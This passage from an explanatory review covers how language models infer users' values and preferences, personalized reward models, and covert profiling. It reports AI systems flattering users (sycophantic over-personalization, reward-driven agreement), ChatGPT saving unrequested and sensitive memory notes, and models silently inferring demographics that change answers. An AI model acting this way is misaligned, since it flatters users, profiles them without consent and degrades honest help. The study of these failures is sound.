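Missing information is easier to notice in a description of a person than in a set of tweets, which may explain why this study's results differ from Piastra and Catellani's. A profile that gives only someone's religion is obviously thin, but a page of tweets looks like plenty of evidence even if none of it bears on openness. The difference probably isn't due to the strength of the models, since GPT-4o is the newer of the two. The survey questions also varied in difficulty, so GPT-4 could gain accuracy by being more certain about the easy ones. Piastra and Catellani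 asked for the same five scores every time, so their model's certainty had to depend on which people it had judged well.

### Acting on a guess

Even a model that can recognise a guess may act on it as if it were a fact. This is one cause of over-personalization, the use of personal information where it doesn't help. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes three forms of it. A chatbot might mention Ana's independence when she asks for a soup recipe (irrelevance), bring up her dog in every answer about travel (repetition), or tell her that quitting after seven months is a great idea because she values freedom (sycophancy). In 1,700 test cases, over-personalization was widespread once models had a memory of the user. Existing fixes helped only a little and often made useful personalization worse.

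Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested what models do when a preference becomes doubtful. In one example, a user who has said she prefers savoury food later mentions that she has been exploring local bakeries. In 82% of such uncertain cases, human annotators favoured a reply that asked, checked or hedged, and in 8.5% they favoured one that simply acted on the old preference.

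The researchers then tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in conversations with 250 invented users. When a preference was uncertain, only 36.9% of the models' replies mainly asked, checked or hedged. These are three of the study's five strategies, so a model choosing at random would have used one of them 60% of the time. The best model, GPT-5.4, reached 62%.

The models did much better when they could choose from four ready-made replies, two of which were suitable, picking a suitable one 82% of the time. Dey and colleagues also found that the models' internal activity contained information about whether a preference was settled, though this didn't control what they wrote. So these models could often detect that a preference was uncertain, but usually acted on it anyway. The invented users had stated their preferences outright, and it may be harder for a model to detect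 that its own inference about someone's values is only a guess.

### What people mistake for accuracy

Repeatable results can be wrong, though people often trust them because they are repeatable. A model that gave everyone the same description would also give repeatable results. Piastra and Catellani set their model's randomness to the minimum, so its scores changed little between runs whether or not they were right. In the interview study by Zhu and colleagues, the scores were also highly repeatable but hardly agreed with self-reports.

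Internal consistency can be just as misleading. In the month-long chat study by Yun and colleagues, Gemini's three answers about face (public image) agreed well with each other (alpha = .78) but barely matched people's own answers (weighted kappa = .07). Its answers about humility were less consistent (alpha = .53) but had the highest kappa. Inconsistency may still be a useful warning, because Gemini's least consistent answers, on power through resources and self-direction of thought, also had very low kappas.

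A plausible explanation can even make people doubt themselves. Gemini underestimated one man's concern for his country's security because he had never discussed it. When he read Gemini's explanation that he didn't really think about the subject, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have been right to change his mind, but Gemini had little evidence, because he had sent only 70 messages, the fewest of any participant.

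In another case, Gemini was 95% confident that a woman strongly wanted to avoid being shamed, and answered 6 for her. It quoted her remark that she lived as if she were "embarrassed to exist". She had answered 3 herself, and explained that she didn't really care what other people thought of her. The quotation was real and the reasoning sounded sensible, but Gemini had mistaken private embarrassment for concern about her public image.

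People accepted inaccurate portraits of themselves long before language models existed. Forer (1949, *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*) gave 39 psychology students a questionnaire and, a week later, gave each a personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, most of them from an astrology book. The students rated how well the sketch described them on a scale from 0 to 5, and 34 of the 39 gave it a 4 or a 5. On average, they accepted about ten of the statements as true.

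Some of the statements were about values. Thirty-seven students agreed that they liked some change and variety, 34 that they prided themselves on thinking independently, and 28 that security was one of their major goals. At least 26 must therefore have accepted both variety and security, which are on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. Ana's portrait contains similar claims about independence and new experiences, so her agreement would be very weak evidence that the model had understood her.

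This effect also occurs with AI. Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, gave 238 people made-up predictions about how they would invest, supposedly from an AI, astrology or a personality test. In the study's reference group, people rated the validity of flattering AI predictions at about 5.1 out of 7. Unflattering predictions scored 1.19 points lower. The study found no clear evidence that analytical thinkers were more sceptical. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) reports that many Chinese social media users find DeepSeek's fortune-telling accurate, sometimes "scarily" so.

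People can find two profiles of themselves equally accurate even when the profiles disagree. The 33 people in the study by Matšenas and colleagues rated their chatbot and questionnaire profiles equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5, but the two sets of scores correlated at only .46 on average. At that level, about 35 people in 100 would score above the median for a typical trait on one profile and below it on the other.

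### Shrinking, averaging, asking and declining

Shrinking means moving an estimate towards the average, as in the tradition example. If text scores and true scores both have a standard deviation of 1, the average squared errors are:

| Method | Formula | Error when r = .30 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the text score at face value | 2(1 − r) | 1.40 |
| Give everyone the average | 1 | 1.00 |
| Shrink the text score | 1 − r² | 0.91 |

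Unless r is above .50, taking text scores at face value is worse than ignoring the texts. In Piastra and Catellani's results, GPT-4o's typical error was larger than the error from giving everyone the group's average score. This was true for all five traits, in both the essays and the tweets. For extraversion in the essays, GPT-4o's error was .265, compared with .20 for the group average. Shrinking GPT-4o's scores toward the group average by the right amount would have reduced its error to about .19, only slightly better than using the average alone.

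Shrinking corrects exaggerated claims, but it doesn't change the order in which a model ranks people, so the model gets no better at telling them apart. It also requires questionnaire scores from similar people, which a chatbot company may not have. A related method keeps a range of possible preferences for each user instead of a single estimate. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), this method lowered the calibration error on PRISM from .084 to .027.

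Averaging several models improves the ranking only a little. In the earlier calculation, it raised the correlation from .30 to at most .36. For someone whose text score is one standard deviation above average, the justified confidence would rise from 62% to 65%. Disagreement between models is still a good reason to say less about someone.

Asking the user a good question can add information that averaging can't. Almost everyone will say yes to "You value your independence, don't you?", as Forer's students showed. An open question, such as why Ana is missing dinner, is more informative. Getting models to ask is a separate problem. Dey and colleagues tried five ways of prompting models to handle uncertainty better, including explicit instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, and none worked consistently. Training on people's preferences between replies worked better, closing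 about a third of the remaining gap in how acceptable the replies were with new kinds of users and conversational styles.

Too many questions would be annoying. Annotators rarely (2.4% of the time) favoured a reply that asked about a preference that was already clear.

The last option is for a model to make no inference when it is uncertain. Dong and colleagues' results suggest that this can work. GPT-4 was right about 80% of the opinions on which it was highly certain, compared with 63% overall, but answering only those would have left 84% of the questions unanswered. Letting models call a comparison a tie, instead of asking them to rate their certainty, was less effective because they rarely did so.

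Suppose a careful model mentions a value only if the formula for honest confidence gives at least a 70% chance that it has put the person on the correct side of the average. With a correlation of .44, as when a chatbot deliberately probed people's personalities, the model could mention about five of the 19 values for a typical user. With a correlation of .30, it could mention about two. With .12, the figure for ordinary assistant requests, it would almost never mention any, so it would probably drop all five claims in Ana's portrait.

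## How reward models learn one user's preferences from a few examples

A company can adapt a chatbot to Ana without writing down what she values, such as her independence. It can show her two replies to the same message, record which one she prefers, and use a handful of these preference pairs to predict her next choices. The program that makes the predictions is called a reward model, and it is personalized if it can give the same reply different scores for different users.

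A preference pair is in one way better evidence than a message, because a choice between two replies at least shows something Ana likes, whereas she wrote her five messages to get things done. But most of the earlier problems remain. The examples are few and often concern one subject, and the model fills the gaps with what other people chose. Her choices may also depend much more on the length or tone of the replies than on her values.

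### One score for everybody

An ordinary reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r. Developers use these numbers to train chatbots: the chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model itself learns from human choices, usually through a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

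The chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log P over all the choices, where P is the predicted probability of each choice.

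The formula has no term for the user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* gives the example of one user who prefers a formal response and another who prefers a casual one. A shared model gives the two responses nearly the same score and satisfies neither user. If 60% of users preferred the formal response, the best shared model would score it log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, points higher. It would then predict that everyone prefers the formal response and be wrong about 40% of users, however much data it had.

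A reward model that scores responses the same way for every user needs no personalization where users agree, as nearly all do in preferring a correct answer to a wrong one. Personalization can therefore improve predictions only for pairs of responses on which users disagree. To improve accuracy overall, it has to gain more on those pairs than it loses on the others by misreading users' preferences.

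### Putting the choices in the prompt

The simplest way to personalize a reward model is to put the user's past choices in its prompt, with each response labeled as chosen or rejected. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether models trained to work this way use the labels. When they swapped the labels, so that the history described someone with the opposite tastes, only 14% of the models' correct predictions changed on average.

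The models did use the history. On one dataset, a model got 97% of its training pairs right with the history and 48% without it. But on new pairs it scored only 53%, compared with 50% for a shared model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions a user had asked before. If so, the models were responding to what people talk about rather than what they prefer. Both models were very small (about half a billion and one billion parameters), and a larger one might use the labels better.

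In a method called SynthesizeMe, a language model reasons about what a user's past choices have in common and writes a persona, a description that then guides later judgments. Like the value profiles discussed earlier, a persona may be wrong about why someone made their choices, but Ana could at least read and correct it.

### A few weights per user

Other methods represent each user by a short list of numbers, the user vector. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, and Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, both build a user's score from components that all users share:

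score for user u = w₁ × component 1 + w₂ × component 2 + … + w_K × component K

Each component is a reward function that scores any response to any prompt. Training first fits the components and a set of weights for each person to the choices of many people. It then freezes the components, so it only has to learn K weights for each new user.

Suppose there are two components, which happen to measure bluntness and length. Ana asks a chatbot several questions about quitting her job, and it shows her five pairs of answers. The answers in each pair are equally long, but one scores a point higher on bluntness. She picks the blunter answer four times.

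1. For each pair, the program subtracts the rejected answer's component scores from the chosen answer's. The result is (+1, 0) four times and (−1, 0) once.
2. It looks for the weights that make these choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry formula. On its own, the formula would give bluntness a weight of log(4/1), or 1.39, which predicts the blunt answer 80% of the time.
3. The method by Shenfeld and colleagues, called PReF, also penalises large weights by adding β/2 times the sum of their squares. With β set to 1, the weight for bluntness falls to 0.68.
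4. For a new pair in which one answer is a point blunter, the program now gives that answer a 66% chance. With a difference of two points, the chance is 80%. The weight for length stays at zero because none of the pairs tested it.

LoRe works similarly but requires the weights to be non-negative and add up to one, so it represents each user as a weighted average of the components.

PReF also selects each new pair to show, picking the one whose outcome is most uncertain given the user's choices so far. For Ana, that would be a pair that differs in length. With simulated users, 15 pairs selected this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones, which fits the earlier finding that a chatbot learns more when it chooses its questions well.

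PReF and LoRe learn their components during training, so the components have no names. *FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) uses features that people can read instead. GPT-4o reads a fixed questionnaire of prompts and responses and proposes features, such as how humorous a response is. A smaller model then scores every response from 1 to 5 on each feature, and training fits one weight per feature for each user. Each user's choices and weights are personal data, and they can stay on the user's own device.

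### Distributions and fast adaptation

A single set of weights doesn't show how much evidence supports it. An earlier method, VPL, converts a user's choices into a probability distribution over possible user vectors. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* introduces VRF, which converts each preference pair into a bell curve over possible preferences and multiplies the curves together. Pairs that give clearer evidence have narrower curves and count for more. In one example, the combined curve is narrow for a user with 19 consistent choices and wide for a user with three. VRF then compares the combined curve with shared curves, one for each component, and gives the closest components the largest weights.

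Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, concentrate on where the weights start. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling or MRM, rehearses the arrival of new users during training. It begins with shared starting weights and adjusts them slightly using some of one person's choices. It then tests the result on that person's other choices, and moves the starting weights so that the next small adjustment will work better. A new user's weights are

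user's weights = starting weights − step size × gradient of the loss on the user's choices

The starting weights act like the group average in the earlier sections, so after three or four choices a "personalized" score may still reflect mostly what other people like. The shared components also limit which preferences any of these methods can represent. If nobody in the training data had a preference, there may be no component for it, in which case no set of weights can express it.

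Instead of a separate user vector, Wang and colleagues alter part of the language model itself. Their method, P-TTT, makes one small change to a matrix of the model's weights for each preference pair:

new matrix = old matrix + η × v × (k_chosen − k_rejected)ᵀ

Here k is the model's internal summary of a response, v is a direction linked to high rewards, and η sets the size of the change. These changes raise the scores of responses that resemble the chosen ones and lower the scores of those that resemble the rejected ones. Because each label determines the sign of a change, swapping the labels has a large effect. When the researchers repeated their label test on P-TTT, 78% of its correct predictions changed.

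### What five choices can show

A simple Bayesian example shows how much five choices can reveal at best. Suppose half of all users are a direct type who choose the blunt answer 70% of the time, and the other half are a gentle type who choose it 30% of the time. Ana has chosen it four times out of five. The chance that she is the direct type is

P(direct) = (0.7⁴ × 0.3) / (0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.3⁴ × 0.7) = 0.93

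Her one gentle choice cancels one of her four blunt ones. The other three each multiply the odds by 0.7/0.3, bringing the odds to about 12.7 to 1.

This confidence depends on how different the two types are. If the direct type chooses the blunt answer 55% of the time and the other type 45%, the same five choices give only a 65% chance that Ana is the direct type. Her next choice is even harder to predict, because direct people sometimes choose the gentle answer. The chance that she picks the blunt answer next is 67% in the earlier example and 51% in this one.

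Both calculations treat the choices as independent evidence about her type. But all five pairs were about quitting her job, and she may want straight answers only on that subject.

Suppose that on any given subject, three-quarters of direct people and one-quarter of gentle people want blunt advice. Someone who wants blunt advice on a subject picks the blunt answer nine times in ten, and someone who doesn't picks it one time in ten. Over many subjects, direct people still choose the blunt answer 70% of the time and gentle people 30%. But if Ana makes five choices that are all about her job, again four blunt and one gentle, the chance that she is the direct type is 75% rather than 93%. A thousand more choices about her job couldn't raise it above 75%, because they would show only what she wants on that subject. With the more similar types, the chance after five choices would be 56% rather than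 65%.

The methods described above don't allow for this. PReF and LoRe add up the evidence from each pair, P-TTT makes one more change to its matrix for each pair, and VRF's combined curve gets narrower with every pair:

variance of combined curve = 1 / Σ(1 / variance of each pair's curve)

None of these calculations accounts for whether five pairs concern five subjects or one. PReF can reduce the problem by sampling its own prompts, but a system that learns from whatever Ana asks during a bad week at work will tend to become too certain of her preferences.

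### Results for real users

Two commonly used datasets contain choices by real people. PRISM covers 1,500 participants from 75 countries who judged responses in their own conversations with chatbots. In tests on PRISM, new users supply very few examples, about four pairs each in the LoRe study and three dialogues each in the MRM study. In Reddit TL;DR, workers chose between two summaries of a Reddit post. Only 40 workers made enough judgments to be useful, and 20 of them serve as new users, with 50 pairs each in the LoRe and MRM studies.

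The table shows the share of new users' remaining choices that each model predicted correctly. A coin flip would score 50%.

| Method | Data | Shared model | Personalized model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe, original test | PRISM | 61.0% | 71.0% | +10.0 |
| LoRe, repeated in the MRM study | PRISM | 64.2% | 63.1% | −1.1 |
| LoRe, repeated in the VRF study | PRISM | 60.2% | 59.7% | −0.5 |
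| MRM | PRISM | 64.2% | 64.9% | +0.7 |
| VRF | PRISM | 60.2% | 61.6% | +1.4 |
| LoRe, original test | Reddit TL;DR | 60.0% | 66.2% | +6.2 |
| LoRe, repeated in the MRM study | Reddit TL;DR | 67.8% | 68.6% | +0.8 |
| MRM | Reddit TL;DR | 67.8% | 69.0% | +1.2 |
| VRF (with more training data) | Reddit TL;DR | 60.4% | 62.4% | +2.0 |

Bose and colleagues report that LoRe gained ten points on PRISM from four examples. That would be remarkable, but two other teams couldn't reproduce it. Part of the discrepancy is that Cai and colleagues compared LoRe with a better shared model. However, LoRe's own score was also eight points lower in their test, and they don't explain why. VPL and SynthesizeMe didn't clearly beat the shared model on PRISM either.

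The remaining gains are small. MRM's improvement on PRISM is seven more correct predictions per thousand. MRM scored slightly higher, 65.2%, when it used a newer model to represent the responses, but the shared model in the comparison still used the older one.

Much of MRM's advantage seems to come from its starting weights. When Cai and colleagues fitted each user's weights without the rehearsal step, accuracy on PRISM dropped to 63.1%, below that of the shared model. Fitting to a few choices can evidently make predictions worse unless the starting weights already reflect what people tend to like. MRM did improve as users supplied more examples, so at least some of its gain probably came from learning individual preferences.

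A model's average accuracy can hide users whose preferences it predicts badly. For the tenth of PRISM users with the lowest scores, MRM's accuracy was only 38%, worse than random guessing. But selecting the lowest scores also selects users whose scores were low by chance. If every user had ten test pairs and MRM had a 65% chance of getting each one right, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37%. To show that a model consistently fails certain people, researchers would need to identify them from one set of their choices and measure the model's accuracy on another.

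As with survey answers, people's inconsistency keeps the highest realistic accuracy below 100%. If people choose their favourite of two replies 80% of the time, no model can predict their choices more often than that. Shown the same pairs twice, those people would make the same choice only 68% of the time, so researchers could estimate the maximum accuracy from how often people repeat their choices. It would also help to know how often people disagree with one another, since personalization can't help where they agree. Researchers can't measure this directly with PRISM because each participant judged responses to different prompts.

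### A benchmark built around personal criteria

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much a model could gain from knowing what a user wants. The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, and lists what that user wants from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that follows the list and another that avoids it. A model can get up to ten relevant items from the user's past questions instead of preference pairs.

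Without any information about the user, Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate model, choosing the right response 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject area. Given the user's actual criteria, it was right 98% to 99% of the time, a gain of more than 20 percentage points. Such high accuracy is probably easier to reach on this test than in real life, because the same model had written the responses from those criteria.

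A model could reach the 76% baseline without being able to guess what strangers want, because many personal criteria overlap with good advice for anyone, such as talking to a supervisor about a problem at work. The rejected responses were also somewhat worse in general, with human raters giving them 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.9 or more for the chosen ones. A simple classifier based only on the frequency of words like "the" and "of" picked the chosen response up to 65% of the time.

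A user's history was hard to use well. Adding it to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. When Ma and colleagues instead trained a separate model to turn the history into a list of likely criteria, accuracy recovered and often rose above the baseline. History also improved accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons when they trained personalized reward models on an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama. VPL, for example, rose from 67.3% to 70.5% on lifestyle questions. But an ordinary shared model built on a smaller Llama scored 71.2% on the same questions without any information about the user.

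### Why simulated users are easier

Personalization looks much more successful with simulated users. On PersonalLLM's simulated users, nine examples per user raised LoRe's accuracy from 86.4% to 93.3%. VRF reached 95.1% on the same dataset, compared with 90.5% for its shared model. On another constructed dataset, P-TTT raised accuracy from 49.9% to 75.4%.

PersonalLLM simulates each user as a weighted combination of ten existing reward models. This builds in LoRe's central assumption, that people's preferences are weighted combinations of shared components. Thonet and colleagues call these users' preferences "highly artificial". Their own simulated users are easier to interpret but no less simple. In one dataset, GPT-4o plays eight users who differ in whether they want expert or childlike explanations, short or detailed ones, and a friendly or impersonal tone. Shenfeld and colleagues created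 84 users by giving each one preferences on two of seven attributes, such as whether responses are long or short.

With users like these, a method only has to infer a few settings that stay the same across subjects. Real people's preferences may vary by subject, such as wanting a short answer about train times but a long one about a diagnosis.

Accuracy also depends on which pairs of responses are used. Bose and colleagues paired each simulated user's highest- and lowest-scoring responses, which are often easy to tell apart without knowing the user. A shared model scored 86% or more on those pairs, but about 49% on PersonalLLM in Wang and colleagues' test.

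Some results that appear to come from real people also involve simulation. PReF needs several people's judgments of the same pair of responses, which PRISM doesn't have, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to supply them. In one comparison, responses that PReF tailored using five choices beat untailored ones 77% of the time, while responses based on participants' own written instructions did so 62% of the time. Language models decided which responses won, so the comparison doesn't show which ones the participants would have liked, or that five choices reveal more than people can say about themselves.

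### Tone and format, or values

Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label the components PReF had learned, and the labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". These resemble the attributes used to create the simulated users, so PReF had learned the kinds of preferences those users were given. But these are preferences about style, and they are little help in inferring whether someone cares more about security or independence.

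The results for real users don't suggest that the methods found much more. In MRM, a second component improved accuracy slightly, and adding more made no noticeable difference. Two weights can't describe a person's priorities among 19 values. People's choices in these datasets may depend mostly on general quality and a little on style, or they may depend on values in ways that a few examples can't reveal.

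Even a component that seems to measure a value would need careful interpretation, because different sets of components can produce identical predictions. Suppose a user has a weight of 1 for brevity and 0 for warmth. We could replace the two components with "brevity plus warmth" and "brevity minus warmth", and give each a weight of 0.5. Every response would get the same score, but the user would now appear to care about two things. Shenfeld and colleagues mention this ambiguity because it makes training unstable. Because of the same ambiguity, a company can't tell what matters to Ana just by looking at her user vector.

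*PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, deliberately trains a reward model on style. The model judges how closely a response matches the style of one or a few texts a person has written, and in the training data, other texts by the same author count as preferred. This suits a program that drafts emails in someone's name, but people don't always want answers in the style they write in. Ana's messages are short and informal, yet she might want a long, careful answer about her contract.

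Li and colleagues also tested whether their model could recognise people's style in kinds of writing it hadn't trained on, such as chat logs and interviews. They report that it generalised about as well as much larger models, although the 439 test pairs came from only three authors. A recognisable style also doesn't imply stable preferences, because a person can write in the same voice everywhere and still want blunt advice about work and gentle advice about family.

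In a second dataset by Thonet and colleagues, choices depend more directly on values. Ten fantasy characters, who differ in moral alignment among other things, each choose one of three actions in 129 situations. But GPT-4o wrote the characters and made their choices, so a model that predicts those choices has learned patterns in GPT-4o's role-playing.

A convincing test for reward models would use pairs of replies that match in length, tone and quality but favour different values. One reply to Ana's question about quitting might stress a steady income, while the other might stress her freedom to choose. Researchers could fit the model to people's choices about work and test it on their choices about family. They could then check whether the user vectors predict these people's PVQ-RR scores better than their groups' average scores do.

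### When predicting choices is enough

A company might reply that it doesn't need to know anyone's values. If a chatbot gives Ana answers she likes, it hardly matters whether she prefers short ones because she is impatient or because she reads them on a small phone. The chatbot would also be relying on choices Ana made rather than on an interpretation of her values that she never asked for.

The best evidence for this view is a test in which Shenfeld and colleagues had 28 volunteers make 15 choices each, then choose between GPT-4o's usual answer and a version tailored to them in 15 more pairs. The volunteers preferred the tailored version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The reward model's components came from simulated users and mostly concerned style, so the system produced answers the volunteers preferred without modelling their values.

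Personalization may not explain the whole gain, since some of the tailored answers may have been better for anyone. Showing volunteers answers tailored to somebody else would separate the two explanations. Still, for everyday questions about style, the company's argument seems right.

Learning a user's preferences from a few choices fails when people make the same choices for different reasons and then face a new kind of decision. Suppose Ana chooses five blunt answers about her job because she works nights and wants to get to bed. Ben makes the same choices because he believes people should always say exactly what they think. The reward model gives them identical user vectors, and the same predictions may suit them equally well as long as both keep asking about work.

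Ana and Ben then each ask for help writing to a friend whose business plan is hopeless. Ben wants the blunt draft, but Ana, who has the day off, wants to spare her friend's feelings. Any reward model that relies only on those five choices will rank the drafts the same way for both, so it will be wrong about one of them.

People can also choose replies that they wouldn't want on reflection. If Ana tends to prefer replies that agree with her, an accurate reward model will predict this, and a chatbot trained on its scores will learn to agree with her more. The model's predictions would still be correct even if she had asked about quitting because she wanted someone to point out the risks.

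Training creates another gap, because it pushes a chatbot towards whatever gets the highest scores, including responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. Ma and colleagues used six general reward models to train a small chatbot and had another language model check how well the new responses met users' personal criteria. The reward models' benchmark rankings correlated at only .37 with the quality of the resulting chatbots. When the reward models instead picked the best of 16 ready-made responses, the correlation was .26. With only six models, correlations of this size could easily be due to chance.

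The least accurate of the six reward models was right about 54% of the time on the benchmark, but training with it produced the second-best chatbot. That chatbot's responses scored .33 for meeting users' criteria, up from .14 before training. A larger reward model from the same family was right about 66% of the time, but training with it lowered the chatbot's score to .08. Ma and colleagues had switched off the usual penalty that keeps a chatbot close to its original behaviour, which probably made such failures more likely.

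## How AI systems can profile users without telling them

A company that fits a user vector to Ana's choices has a profile of her that she has never seen. Covert profiling means inferring and using characteristics that a person hasn't stated, without telling them. An AI system can hold such a profile in three places, and Ana's chance of finding out depends on which one it is.

| Where the profile is | What goes in | What the system keeps | Who can read it | How it changes replies |
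|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written memories | Past conversations | Short notes in plain language | The company and usually the user | The system adds the notes to later prompts |
| User vector | Choices, ratings or survey answers | A list of numbers | The company, after extra analysis | The numbers change which replies score highest, or steer the model directly |
| Internal activity | The current conversation and any memories added to it | Usually nothing once the chat is over | Someone with access to the model's workings | The activity determines each word of the reply |

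### What ChatGPT writes down

If Ana's chatbot has a memory, it might save the note "User avoids family dinners" and use it months later when she asks for holiday ideas. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied such notes in real ChatGPT accounts. Eighty regular users, mostly from Europe and the United States, requested their chat histories under EU data-protection law and donated them. The researchers found 2,050 memory entries across 65 of the accounts.

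Only 84 of the entries (4%) followed a message in which the user apparently asked ChatGPT to remember or forget something. ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked. The researchers identified requests by looking for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed a few, but probably not enough to change the percentages much. According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT can save details that might be useful later without a request. Users who know to look can read and delete the entries, which makes this the least hidden of the three kinds of profile.

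Under OpenAI's policy, ChatGPT shouldn't save sensitive information, such as someone's religion or health, unless the user explicitly asks. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the entries ChatGPT had saved about participants with the definitions in EU law. GPT-4o classed 28% of the entries as containing personal data and 7% as containing data from the law's most sensitive categories, usually about health. About 54% of participants had at least one entry in these sensitive categories. These figures are approximate, since GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' labels only 74% of the time on a sample of 100 entries.

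About half of the entries (52%) described the user's state of mind. One recorded that the user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". Nearly three-quarters of these psychological entries mentioned a desire, while only 14% mentioned an emotion. A long list of someone's desires is better evidence of their values than five requests for help, although desires and values aren't the same thing.

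Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of the memories are "directly grounded in user context". That figure seems to be the average share of a note's words that also appear in the user's history, including earlier notes. By this measure, the false note "She hates family" would score 100% for Ana, because all three words appear in her messages. A more useful check used GPT-4o to judge whether each note followed from the history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported, though some of the last group may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o wasn't given.

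In one of the weaker cases, a user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. That is probably true, but the user might have been making a playlist for a friend. The chatbot could similarly turn Ana's request for an excuse into a note that she dislikes her family, and would then treat that guess as a fact.

### What a user vector can reveal

The numbers in a user vector can be related to the user's religion and age, even though none of them is labelled that way. There doesn't seem to be a published test of whether vectors fitted to people's choices between chatbot replies reveal their demographics or politics. The closest evidence comes from recommendation services and surveys.

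Services that recommend films or music often represent each user by a list of numbers learned from what that user has watched or played. *RAID* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these lists reveal age and gender, which the services had not used in training. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the users, whose age and gender they knew, and tested it on the rest. With film ratings, it identified gender with a balanced accuracy of 70% to 75% (chance is 50%) and placed users in one of three age groups with 57% to 62% (chance is 33%). With one of the music datasets, it identified gender 62% to 68% of the time but did no better than chance on age.

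In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) built a program that converts a person's answers to the World Values Survey into a vector of 32 numbers meant to represent their values. The program uses the vector to adjust the internal activity of a small Llama model so that it answers more like that person. The main direction of these adjustments was religious traditionalism, which combined religiosity and traditional morality with opposition to immigration. For people whose answers the program hadn't trained on, the adjusted model's position on a scale of religious traditionalism correlated at .73 with their own. The program could also choose which questions to ask, and about eight of the 131 questions gave 94% of the improvement in accuracy that came from a person's full set of answers.

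So a short list of unlabelled numbers can contain a lot of information about someone's religion and politics, but these people had answered direct questions about both. A few choices between blunt and gentle replies contain far less information, and vectors fitted to real users' choices have barely improved predictions of their next choices. A vector that can hardly predict which reply Ana will prefer probably reveals little about how she votes. Thousands of choices on many subjects might reveal much more.

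Other organisations may also be able to infer users' traits from these vectors. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) notes that companies frequently share such vectors with outside service providers. A provider that knows the age or politics of some users could train a classifier like the one in *RAID* and apply it to the other users.

### A model's picture of the user during a chat

A chatbot with no memory and no user vector can still form a picture of Ana while it reads her messages. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, found a way to display that picture to the user. They worked with Llama 2, an open model, in four steps:

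1. They had language models write thousands of conversations by invented users with a known age, gender, education or social class.
2. They gave Llama 2 each conversation, added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the model's internal activity at that point.
3. They trained linear probes to estimate the user's group from this activity. The probes were right about 94% to 98% of new invented users.
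4. They trained a second set of probes to find directions in the activity that would change the model's picture of the user, and pushed the activity along them.

The last step showed that the model's picture of the user affects its answers. Llama 2 normally suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's social class to low, it answered that there were no direct flights. In a later test, a participant planning a ten-day trip to the Maldives also set the user's social class to low, and the itinerary shrank to eight days.

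Nineteen people used the dashboard in that test. After six exchanges, it was right 78% of the time about their age group, gender and education. But all 19 had university degrees, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. A dashboard that always showed "adult", "college and beyond" and "female" would have been right about 86% of the time (assuming the two oldest were under 65), so the 78% is no evidence that the probes could tell these participants apart.

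Probes trained on invented users may also work poorly on real conversations. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on messages with explicit cues about the user. The probes scored .98 or .99 out of 1 on similar messages, but about .4 on natural conversations. A method that learned from natural conversations scored about .7. These scores measure how well a probe matches what the model would answer about the user, so a probe can score well even when the model is wrong about the user.

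Holmov and colleagues could also change these beliefs. In one Llama model, their method changed the targeted belief 78% of the time, compared with 13% for a random intervention of the same size. But it also changed the model's other beliefs about the user 37% of the time. If the beliefs are linked, a model's wrong guess about Ana's education could affect its guess about her income.

Indirect hints about a user can change a model's answers to ordinary requests. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) gave five open models pairs of conversations that differed only in hints about the user, such as a mention of Kwanzaa or of playground games. Each conversation ended with a request for five film recommendations. The hints changed the recommendations significantly in 31 of 45 combinations of model and user group. Hints that the user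 was Black or a child had an effect in all five models, while hints that the user was white had no effect in any of them. One possible explanation is that the models assume a white user by default, so their usual recommendations already reflect that assumption.

Where the recommendations changed clearly, larger changes generally went with larger differences in the models' internal activity. The highest correlation was .87, for one model and one group. The relationship was weak where the recommendations barely changed.

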